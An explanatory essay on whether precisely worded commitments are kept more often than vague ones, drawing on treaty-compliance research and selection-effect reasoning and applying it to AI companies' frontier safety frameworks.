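# Whether precisely worded commitments are better kept than vague ones

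## What do "precise" and "kept" mean?

A commitment is a public promise by a government, company or other organisation to act in a certain way. Some commitments are vague, like a manufacturer's promise to buy its raw materials responsibly. Others are precise, like a promise to buy no soy from land cleared after a stated date. People who grade the safety pledges of artificial intelligence (AI) companies tend to give precise wording higher marks, and it seems natural to expect organisations to keep precise promises more often than vague ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from subjects far from AI.

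Suppose two AI developers promise safety testing. One writes that it will test new models for dangerous abilities "as appropriate". The other promises to run a named test, say a fixed set of questions about making pathogens, before each release. The second promise seems more trustworthy, and it may be, but perhaps that developer was already running the test and would have continued without a promise. Perhaps outsiders can't find out whether the test took place. And the developer that wrote "as appropriate" may have a large testing team and sincerely intend to do the testing. The everyday words "precise" and "kept" don't distinguish between these possibilities.

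### Frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks contain both precise and vague promises. In these documents, AI developers say how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do at given danger levels. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first dates from September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Nine of the twelve name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine also state conditions for halting a model's deployment.

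Much of this takes the form of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general pattern: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. Developers often rewrite these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

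Several groups grade the frameworks. A bindingness score is a number that expresses how firmly and exactly a text constrains its maker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) come close to producing one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They marked the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider", but a document also gets marks for including a practice at all, so the total only partly measures precision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies, with a separate grade for safety frameworks that ranges from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

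Stelling and colleagues write that a developer with good habits but a thin document may score too low, and one with a detailed document but poor follow-through may score too high. Anyone who uses such a score to forecast behaviour is therefore assuming that developers who word their commitments firmly and exactly are also more likely to keep them.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The standard vocabulary for analyzing such texts comes from the study of treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international arrangements along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

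Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a party, so that others may judge the party's conduct under the general rules and procedures of law. It is highest for unconditional duties, lower for duties softened by escape clauses or verbs like "endeavor", and lowest in documents whose signatories expressly deny any intent to create legal duties. Precision is how far a text specifies who must do what, when, and by what test. The most precise rules raise only narrow questions of interpretation, while the least precise are so general that nobody can determine whether a given act complies. Delegation is the authority that the parties give to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules.

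The dimensions vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise, because it forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what that covers.

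The Sherman Act is vague, but judges rather than companies decide what it means, and their rulings make the law more exact over time. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no court or agency has that job, the parties a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. An AI developer that promises testing "as appropriate" in a voluntary document likewise gets to decide what "appropriate" means.

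Obligation can also change while the wording stays the same. Anthropic calls its own policy "a voluntary framework". In September 2026, six large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment with the White House. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it leaves the industry regulating itself. California's Senate Bill 53, however, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and "comply with" it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Such laws can give legal force to what was only a public statement, though Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. Precision matters under such laws because a regulator will struggle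 to show that a company broke a promise to do what it "may consider".

Compliance is deliberately left out of all three definitions, because if it were part of what "legalized" meant, nobody could ask whether legalization increases compliance. Abbott and colleagues leave out the strictness of a rule's content for a similar reason, and readers of safety pledges often overlook that strictness is separate from legalization.

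### A precise promise can be easy, and it can be uncheckable

Stringency is how far a commitment requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this "depth" and illustrate why it matters with a story. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by three quarters has hurt her district's school orchestras. She attends fifteen of their concerts and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a count of broken promises means little unless we know how hard the promises were to keep.

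A developer that already runs a two-hour chemistry quiz on every model could promise to run that quiz before each release, which would be precise but trivial. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave Russia an emissions target that was exact to the percentage point but required very little. The treaty measured cuts against the year 1990. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts that this baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy, so Russia had made huge reductions before the treaty required any.

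A promise can also be vague but demanding. A developer might write that it will release no model until it is convinced that the model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. This sets no test for being convinced, but a company that took it seriously could still hold back a finished product for months. Abbott and colleagues give a similar example, which they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 leaves them at 50. Abbott and colleagues caution in the same footnote that for most rules, and where no third party has the job of interpreting them, general wording lets people read the rule in their own favour.

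A commitment is verifiable if outsiders could find out that someone had broken it. Precision helps, because observers can hardly spot a breach if they don't know what would count as one, but it isn't enough. For example, a company could promise that two engineers will spend forty hours attacking a model's safeguards before any employee uses it, and will record the results in a confidential log. Every term of that promise is definite, but no outsider could tell whether the engineers had spent the forty hours.

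Whaling is a historical example of both problems. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) reports that for most of the whaling treaties' history, their catch quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted, and compliance looked nearly perfect. Later evidence suggested that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have gone far over the limits. A quota is about as precise as a rule can be, but for years that precision did not expose the false reports.

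Current AI pledges fall between the confidential log and something anyone can see. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its models' safeguards that worked at least as well as the outside participants in its reward program. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met the goal early. The deadline and the yardstick were clear, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. By contrast, outsiders could see for themselves that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's test results), although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

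### Compliance, effectiveness and the effect of wording

A party complies with a commitment when it behaves as the commitment prescribes. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, takes this definition from the political scientist Oran Young, who counted only "significant" departures as violations. The compliance rate is the share of commitments that parties complied with.

The rate at which promises are kept is often hard to calculate. Simmons points out that for standing rules it is far from clear what the denominator should be. If a developer promises to test every model, releases ten and tests nine, it could be scored as breaking its one promise or as keeping nine out of ten. When no model ever reaches the capability stated in an if-then commitment, one scorer may record the promise as kept and another may leave it out, so their rates will differ although they agree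 on every fact. Vague promises are even harder to score, because the true rate has no definite value until someone decides what conduct "as appropriate" requires.

Simmons calls a commitment effective if the problem it was supposed to address shrinks, for example if there is less pollution or less danger from AI models. Compliance does not guarantee this. A developer might run its named test before every release, as promised, and the test might still miss the ability that makes the model dangerous. Raustiala gives "effectiveness" a more modest meaning, the desired changes in behaviour that a rule causes, because many other forces act on the underlying problem. "Change in conduct" is a less confusing name for this.

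Conduct can change a good deal under a rule that people keep breaking. Los Angeles exceeded the federal limits on ozone pollution on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and, by the government's estimate, on fewer than 60 in 1999, but it was out of compliance the whole time. Raustiala grants that other factors may have contributed, but thinks few would deny the Clean Air Act some of the credit. Some scholars go further and want to drop compliance as a measure. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lisa Martin's *Against Compliance* argues that compliance is the wrong thing to study if one wants to know what international law causes states to do. The blogger accepts part of this argument but is not ready to give compliance up.

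The effect of wording is the difference between how a party would act after making a promise in precise terms and how it would act after making the same promise in vague ones. This is narrower than the effect of the promise itself, which is the difference between making it and promising nothing. Nobody can observe the same party under both the precise and the vague version, so researchers look for situations that come close.

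In the 1990s, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Raustiala, drawing on a study by Robert King and Cass Sunstein, reports that most residents drove much as before, while the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. This rise can't simply be attributed to the vague wording, because most of the fast drivers came from out of state. Some may have come for the open roads, which would mean that the mix of drivers changed along with the rule. The new standard was probably also less stringent than the old limit, as well as less precise.

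### Three readings of "better kept"

The claim that precise commitments are "better kept" can mean three things, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. One hundred developers promise to run the named test before their next release, and another hundred promise testing "as appropriate". We can generously assume that everyone agrees the vague promise requires at least one serious test.

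Of the developers with the precise promise, 70 run the test, and outsiders notice all 30 that don't. Of those with the vague promise, 60 do any serious testing. Outsiders can identify a breach by only ten of the other 40, so 30 breaches go unobserved. On the first reading, "better kept" means a higher measured rate, which is the share of promises that observers record as kept. That rate is 90% for the vague promises and 70% for the precise ones. On the second reading, it means a higher true rate, the share of developers that did what they promised, and the precise promises are better kept, by 70% to 60%.

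On the third reading, a commitment is better kept if its wording causes a larger change in conduct. Suppose 65 of the hundred developers with the precise promise would still have tested if they had written "as appropriate" instead. Precise wording then accounts for five of the ten points between the two groups. The other five are a selection effect, because the developers willing to name a test were already more likely to do one. Wording can also change conduct without raising the compliance rate. A developer that used to test for two weeks, promises ten and manages six has tripled its testing, even though it broke its promise.

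Which reading matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone forecasting whether a given developer will run its test needs only the true rate among similar developers with similar promises, and doesn't need to know why it is high. A regulator or campaigner deciding whether to press a reluctant company for exact language needs the third reading, because a high rate among companies that volunteered such language could be badly misleading.

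## Why do parties break their commitments?

How much precise wording helps depends on why parties break their commitments. A party that misunderstood its promise might have kept a clearer one, but clearer wording helps much less when a party lacks the means to comply or expects to gain by cheating. Scholars of treaties argued about these reasons for much of the 1990s.

### The managerial account

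Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, presume that states generally mean to keep their treaties. They admit that this is an assumption, because nobody knows how to measure how often states comply. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is plausible for three reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of repeatedly weighing its advantages and disadvantages. States don't have to sign treaties that don't suit them, and they feel some duty to obey the ones they sign.

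If deliberate violation is rare, most breaches must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes offer three, one of which is ambiguous language. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and later admitted that this was a breach. Washington alleged other violations of arms treaties every year, which Chayes and Chayes regard as open to dispute.

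Another cause is limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The last cause is time, because rebuilding an industry takes years. A party that is moving towards compliance can look like a violator if it is assessed early.

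Chayes and Chayes recommend a different remedy for each cause: better dispute resolution for ambiguity, technical and financial aid for incapacity, and openness about each party's conduct to bring national policies into line over time. They expect these measures to raise compliance with little need for punishment.

Chayes and Chayes are cautious about adding "write clearer treaties" to that list. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests was two or three pages long, while the later START treaty on nuclear arsenals was as thick as a telephone book, because American negotiators wanted to leave less room for interpretation. But a detailed treaty invites the argument that whatever it omits is allowed, and "precision generates loopholes", as in the American tax code. Where parties trust whoever will apply a rule, a general standard may work better.

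### The enforcement reply

Downs and colleagues named this view the "managerial school". They agree that compliance is usually good and punishment rare, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to write, and they may choose ones that demand little. Members gain little by cheating on such treaties, so little enforcement is needed. Members would be more tempted to cheat on stricter treaties.

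Suppose the factories of two countries pollute each other's air, and each government promises to cut its own emissions. Under a shallow treaty, the cut costs each country $1 billion a year and its neighbour's cut is worth $4 billion a year to it, so each comes out $3 billion ahead. A deep treaty doubles the cuts. The benefit to each country doubles to $8 billion, but the cost rises to $4 billion because the cheapest reductions come first, so each comes out $4 billion ahead.

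A government that skips its emissions cut for a year saves the cost, whatever its neighbour does. If both governments skip their cuts, both lose the gains from cooperation, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The prospect of losing future gains can keep them in the treaty, for example if any cheating means that both countries return to their old emissions for a fixed number of years. This threat deters less when governments place less value on future gains. A government might value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after at 81 cents.

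| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain if both comply | 3 | 4 |
| Gain from cheating for one year | 1 | 4 |
| Loss from a one-year suspension | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Loss from a two-year suspension | 5.1 | 6.8 |

A one-year suspension deters cheating on the shallow treaty, but the deep one needs a two-year suspension. Downs and colleagues also find that deeper commitments need longer punishments, using a model of two countries with tariffs of 100%. A 5% tariff cut needs the threat of two periods of punishment, and even the threat of returning to the old tariffs forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

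In this calculation, wording matters because it affects how likely a cheat is to be punished. Suppose loose wording lets a cheat escape punishment half the time. The expected loss from a two-year suspension of the deep treaty then falls from 6.8 to 3.4, which is less than the 4 gained by cheating, so the treaty fails. The shallow treaty survives the same loose wording, because half of 2.7 is still more than 1. Harsher punishment can also make up for vagueness. A third year of suspension would raise the expected loss under the loosely worded deep treaty to 4.9, which is more than the gain from cheating. But if nobody is willing to suspend anything, a party gains by cheating under either treaty, however exact the text.

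### Arms, trade and the environment

Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that required large changes in behavior but had no enforcement, and found few. The first Soviet–American agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the reductions credited to the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it.

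Two arms treaties are exceptions. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut nuclear warheads by 40%, though neither had provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system fell apart, so nobody can say how much these treaties changed what Moscow did. That answer is weaker for the missile treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

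The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s is the most useful case for studying wording, because it was ambitious, members often broke it, and it mixed exact clauses with vague ones. It did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which made it hard to say how far Japan had broken its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. But it also set exact limits in tons. Navies could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American conversions came to nearly 36,000 each. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser exceeded their announced sizes by 20%. None of these excesses came from misreading the numbers. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

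Enforcement of trade agreements became stronger as the agreements became more demanding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments protected favoured industries, and few of them tried to excuse this as confusion about the rules. A country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings take effect unless every member objects. If the loser neither stops the violation nor pays compensation, the winner automatically gets permission to retaliate. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement.

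Eleven international fishing commissions issued ambitious rules with weak enforcement, and compliance was poor, but ambiguity in the rules was not a major cause. Rich countries could have monitored their fleets, but they saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the limits.

Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples to a sweeping claim, so the cases can't show how common each cause of breach is. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a broader check of fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74. However, the researchers scored depth by how much conduct had changed since the signing, not by how much the text required,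 so a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. The correlation shows that stronger enforcement goes with greater changes in conduct, but not that demanding treaties fail without enforcement.

### Vagueness by accident and on purpose

Chayes and Chayes attribute ambiguity mainly to the limits of language and foresight, although they note that negotiators sometimes cover a disagreement with a formula that "can mean what each party wants it to mean". Downs gives this deliberate vagueness much more weight. Negotiators may include a vague clause because it lets them announce an agreement they could not otherwise have reached. A government that later breaks the treaty for other reasons can then claim that the text was unclear.

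He proposes a way to tell the difference. If the vagueness is innocent, the parties should be eager to clarify the text once a problem appears, and able to do so fairly easily. If they left the clause vague because they couldn't agree, they will fail to agree on a clarification for the same reason.

Downs has similar doubts about capacity. Governments decide how much money and staff to devote to carrying out a treaty, so a shortage may reflect a lack of interest. Aid can then reward the neglect, and other members may conclude that falling short brings little penalty.

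The Chayeses defend the managerial side in their later book, arguing that treaties rarely authorize sanctions, that members rarely use them, and that sanctions would probably fail anyway (quoted in Tallberg 2002, *Paths to Compliance*). Downs replies that successful deterrence would also make punishment rare, so its rarity doesn't settle the dispute.

Chayes and Chayes also think shallow treaties can be useful as a first step. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer committed members to little more than cooperating on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to eliminate it by the same date. Downs attributes much of this progress to chemical companies, which had developed substitutes and so had reason to support a ban.

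The Krasnoyarsk radar case shows that much of the disagreement is about what counts as enforcement. Chayes and Chayes present it as a success for persuasion. In their account, years of argument left the Soviet Union without excuses, and it agreed to dismantle the radar while the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome. Downs counts any threat that offsets the gain from cheating as enforcement, so by his definition this was enforcement too.

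### Using both

Tallberg argues that help and punishment work best together, and his main evidence comes from the European Union. When the European Commission suspects that a member state is breaking EU law, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. If that fails, it sends a formal notice, then a detailed legal opinion, and finally takes the case to court. Between 1978 and 2000 it sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve longest-standing members. About 38% of those cases reached the legal opinion stage and 11% went to court. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed daily fines in 21 cases, and only one, over waste dumping in Crete, ended with a fine.

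Forty percent of the cases the Commission closed in 1999 ended before any formal notice. Some governments may have given in early, and some suspicions may have been unfounded, so this figure is not the share of breaches that unclear wording caused.

Tallberg also finds both kinds of cause. Germany and Spain faced the same EU directives on air pollution. The directives followed the German approach, so Germany had no trouble with them, but Spanish authorities refused to put them into effect because upgrading their system would have cost too much. The wording was the same for both countries, so it can't explain the difference. Finland's problem was capacity, because its self-governing Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and held up the adoption of EU rules. Once Finland found a way around this, the proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Siegel (2006), in *Law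 and Order in the European Union*, argues that the two accounts don't adequately explain compliance with European law, even in combination.

### What better wording could fix

Honest misreading is the easiest cause to remove. If "as appropriate" leaves an AI developer's staff unsure whether a minor update needs safety testing, a list of the releases that need it will tell them. Deliberate vagueness is harder to remove, because the party that wanted it has to agree to exact wording. That party may refuse to sign, or may agree only in return for an easier target.

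Some parties break commitments because they have no testing team or their legislature is slow, and better wording fixes neither problem. A precise deadline can also increase the number of recorded breaches. EU members normally get two years to turn a directive into national law, but Sweden's ordinary legislative procedure often takes longer, which accounts for most of the relatively few proceedings against it. If the directives had required new laws "in due course", Sweden could have moved at the same pace without breaking any rule.

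Exact wording also doesn't make cheating less profitable. If a rival is about to launch a competing model, a developer saves just as much time by skipping a named test as by skipping a vaguely described one. The exact promise restrains the developer more only if someone can find out that it skipped the test and is willing to penalize it.

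## Do parties make precise promises only when they already mean to keep them?

A party that expects to break a promise has more reason to avoid exact wording than one that intends to keep its promise, because exact wording makes a breach easier to point out. If many parties choose their wording this way, precise promises will be kept more often than vague ones even if the wording doesn't change anyone's conduct.

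### How selection can produce a gap

Suppose that 100 AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities. Fifty are willing to test, and 95% of them will do so whether their promise is vague or precise. The other fifty are reluctant, and 40% of them will test if their promise is vague, compared with 50% if it is precise. Each developer chooses its own wording, and 80% of the willing developers choose precise wording, compared with only 20% of the reluctant ones.

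| | Chose precise terms | Chose vague terms |
|---|---|---|
| Willing developers | 40 | 10 |
| Reluctant developers | 10 | 40 |
| Share that test | 86% | 51% |
| Share that would test under precise terms | 86% | 59% |
| Share that would test under vague terms | 84% | 51% |

The compliance rate is 35 points higher for the precise promises than for the vague ones. But if all 100 developers had to use precise terms, 72.5% would test, compared with 67.5% if they all had to use vague ones, so precise wording would raise average compliance by only 5 points.

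The general formula is:

observed gap = (P − C) + (C − V)

P is the compliance rate of the parties that chose precise terms, and V is the rate of those that chose vague terms. C is the rate the parties with precise terms would have had with vague ones. So P − C is the effect of wording on those parties, and C − V is the selection effect. In the example, the effect of wording is 86 − 84 = 2 points and the selection effect is 84 − 51 = 33 points.

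With two types of party, the selection effect is the difference in the share of willing parties between precise and vague terms, multiplied by the difference in how often willing and reluctant parties test under vague terms. Willing developers make up 80% of those with precise terms and 20% of those with vague terms, a difference of 0.6. Under vague terms, willing developers are 55 percentage points more likely to test than reluctant ones. The selection effect is therefore 0.6 × 55, or 33 percentage points.

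Nobody can observe C, so a list of kept and broken promises can't show how much of the gap comes from selection. The effect of wording can also differ between groups. Precise terms add only 2 points for the developers that chose them, most of which would have tested anyway, but would add 8 points for the developers that chose vague terms. A campaigner who persuaded those developers to accept precise terms would therefore achieve more than the 5-point average suggests, though far less than 35 points.

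### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have disagreed about this problem in the case of Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. A government that accepts the article promises to let people obtain foreign currency for everyday international payments, such as import bills and interest. Members can delay acceptance indefinitely but can't formally withdraw it. The dispute is about signing rather than precision, since every government that signs accepts the same text. The case is still useful here because the same formula applies if P stands for signers and V for non-signers.

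The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. In the raw data, countries restricted payments in 26% of the observations where they had signed and 76% of those where they hadn't.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared signers with non-signers, allowing for growth, foreign-currency reserves, swings in import and export prices, borrowing from the IMF, and the time since a country last had restrictions. In her main comparison, the probability of restrictions was 87% for a non-signer and 69% for a similar signer. This 18-point gap was wider, at about 27 points, for countries two years past their last restriction, and it almost vanished after six years. Her explanation is that signing raises the expectations of traders and investors, so a government that later breaks the rule damages its reputation with them.

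This method assumes that the economic variables capture everything that makes a country both likely to sign and likely to behave well. Simmons acknowledges in a footnote that her model doesn't correct for the decision to sign, and reports a reviewer's view that the economic variables probably already correct for it.

Von Stein (2005) doubts the reviewer's view in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. A government may sign because its leaders are committed to open markets, and that commitment, which no economic statistic measures directly, would keep them from restricting payments anyway. She was also suspicious of the timing, because among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions started to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged a country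 to lift its restrictions first and only then encouraged it to sign.

Her statistical model has three linked equations, which predict whether a country signs, whether a signer restricts payments, and whether a non-signer does. The model allows the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restricting. For signers this correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict. The correlation for non-signers was also negative, but it could have been due to chance.

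Von Stein then took an average non-signer and predicted what it would have done if it had signed. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She concludes that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Preparing to sign takes political effort that a half-hearted government won't make, so markets can treat a signature as evidence of a government's commitment even if signing barely constrains it.

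Von Stein disputes the objection that governments lift restrictions early because they know signing will bind them, which would make the treaty a cause of the early change too. She replies that countries were more likely to restrict after the year they signed than during it, which is odd behaviour for a government protecting its reputation. She also found that future signers restricted less than countries that never signed, even when signing was still a long way off.

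Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. If breaking a treaty has serious consequences, governments that expect to break it should stay out, so a treaty that constrains its members will also screen them. Even a sincere government may later face a crisis that tempts it to impose restrictions the treaty forbids, and having signed can still hold it back. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to wording. If precise terms make the consequences of a breach worse, they should also discourage reluctant parties from signing. A large selection effect is therefore not evidence that wording has no effect.

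Simmons and Hopkins also criticize von Stein's statistics. Her model needs some variables that affect signing but have no direct effect on restrictions, and they say she gives no reason to think that hers qualify. The model also assumes that the unmeasured causes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. Finally, it includes a marker for the years after a country signed. Only signers have such years, so the marker predicts signing perfectly, and the model can't produce reliable estimates however much data it has.

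In their most telling test, they reran her model without the correction for selection. The largest effect was then 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 when the correction was included. Most of the drop from the original 27 points therefore came from other modeling choices, especially how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate using matching, which pairs each signer with a similar non-signer. They started with 66 signers that they could follow from four years before signing to one year after. Each match had to have restricted payments in the same number of the four years before signing. It also needed a similar estimated chance of signing, based on economic conditions and signs of political will such as membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled in missing data.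 They estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points.

That interval includes both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27. Matching also assumes that no unmeasured difference remains within the pairs. Von Stein doubted that assumption, although the measures of political will make it more plausible. The matched signers were also unusual. In the one matched sample that the article describes in detail, about two thirds of them still had restrictions the year before they signed. The IMF generally did not let countries sign while they restricted payments, so the entry requirement, rather than the promise, may have led some of these governments to lift their restrictions.

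Even the highest of these estimates is little more than half of the raw 50-point gap, so simply comparing signers with non-signers would have badly overestimated the effect of signing. Von Stein's screening explanation also depends on an obstacle to signing, which the IMF supplied by discouraging governments that weren't ready. An AI developer can publish an exact-sounding safety framework without anyone's approval, so exact wording may be a weaker sign that the developer means to follow it.

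### Do officials avoid promises they expect to break?

Selection of this kind happens only if decision-makers care whether they will be able to keep a promise. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor tested this in *No False Promises* (2017) with 95 experienced Americans, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. Each read about a proposed trade agreement. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and the others read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. They then rated how likely they were to sign, on a scale of five bands from 0–20% to 81–100%.

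Next, the researchers told everyone there was a 50% chance that the United States would be unable to meet its obligations, and asked again how likely they were to sign. The number who put their chance above 60% fell from 61 of the 95 to 36, and the average answer fell by about 15 percentage points.

The threat of formal punishment increased the fall by only about 3 points, which could easily be chance, although a sample of 95 could also miss a moderate effect. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect that the officials were thinking of slower consequences, such as a damaged reputation or other countries refusing to cooperate. In support of this, patient people reacted more strongly to the news. The study measured patience by offering a series of choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. Since nobody can assign patience at random, this finding is only a correlation.

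The main result has weaknesses too. Everyone received the bad news, so the 15-point fall comes from comparing answers before and after it, without a control group. The researchers also reminded everyone that breaking the agreement could hurt the country's credibility, which may have prompted some of the caution. Finally, the treaty was imaginary, so turning it down had no real consequences.

Still, the experiment makes it plausible that officials hold back from promises they expect to break. It also shows that this restraint is incomplete, since more than a third of the participants remained likely to sign an agreement that their country had an even chance of breaking. Officials who worry about a breach might well prefer loose wording to staying out altogether, but the experiment didn't include a vaguer version of the treaty, so it can't show how many would.

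### Who writes vague text?

There is little evidence on who chooses vague wording. A 2022 index measures the share of sentences in a treaty that contain at least one of 54 loose words, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "necessary". The average across the founding treaties of 76 international organisations is 9.3%. Scores range from zero for the short declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to 23.4% for the Helsinki Final Act, which led to today's Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

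That zero shows the limits of counting words, because a document can contain none of the words on the list and still specify very little. The Southeast Asian founders wanted to cooperate without much formal procedure, so they wrote a brief text that left a great deal open.

With that caveat, loose words are more common where exactly one major power was among the founders, and where members gave more authority to permanent staff. This may be because a dominant country can use vague rules to get its way without openly breaking them, and because staff with real authority need room to deal with problems the founders didn't foresee. However, a different measure of unequal power, based on members' material resources, showed no such link to vagueness. The number of founding members had no clear association with it either.

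If these patterns are real, vague text doesn't always come from reluctant parties. It may reflect one member's bargaining power, or confidence in the people who will apply the rules. All members of a treaty get the same text, so a reluctant government's main choice is whether to join. A company that writes its own pledge can fit the wording to what it expects to do, so selection can affect company pledges more than treaties.

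A party's capacity to keep a promise could matter as well as its willingness. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) presents a mathematical model of environmental treaties between countries whose institutions differ in how well they turn policies into results. For example, a country where many people evade taxes needs a higher carbon tax to achieve the same cut in emissions. Each country knows its own capacity but not the others'. The model predicts that countries with strong institutions will be more likely to accept precise treaties and comply with them, because they can meet exact targets more cheaply. An outsider might therefore credit the precise wording for compliance that owed much to strong institutions.

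In this model, the wording itself affects what governments do, because vagueness makes a breach harder to see and so less embarrassing. Precision, a, runs from 0 to 1, and r is the weight a government gives its international reputation relative to its voters' wishes. A government with average institutions moves a fraction ar/(1 + ar) of the way from the policy it would choose alone to the policy best for all the members together. If r is 1, it goes halfway under a perfectly precise treaty, a third of the way under a half-precise one, and nowhere under a completely vague one. If r is 0, precision makes no difference.

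The model's predictions about who joins are less clear. When countries' capacities vary evenly from low to high, greater precision reduces membership and also deters the most capable countries, which would join mainly to get others to do more.

Kassab and Zaki tested their predictions on five treaties about the climate and the ozone layer, using data from 1980 to 2018. They report that vaguer treaties are associated with fewer ratifications and, among countries that do ratify, with higher carbon dioxide emissions. But they set a country's vagueness score to the treaty's vagueness if the country had ratified it and to zero if it hadn't. Because the score depends on the decision to ratify, it can't show how vagueness affects that decision. The emissions result is also weak, because it was statistically significant only in the version with the most control variables, and two of the five treaties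 were about chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The model is a reasonable account of how capacity could produce selection, but these data add little support for it.

### When distrusted parties get the exact terms

Selection can also make precise promises look worse than they are. A bank may lend to an old customer on a short, general contract and give a risky borrower pages of exact conditions. If the risky borrower defaults more often, the exact conditions may not be the cause.

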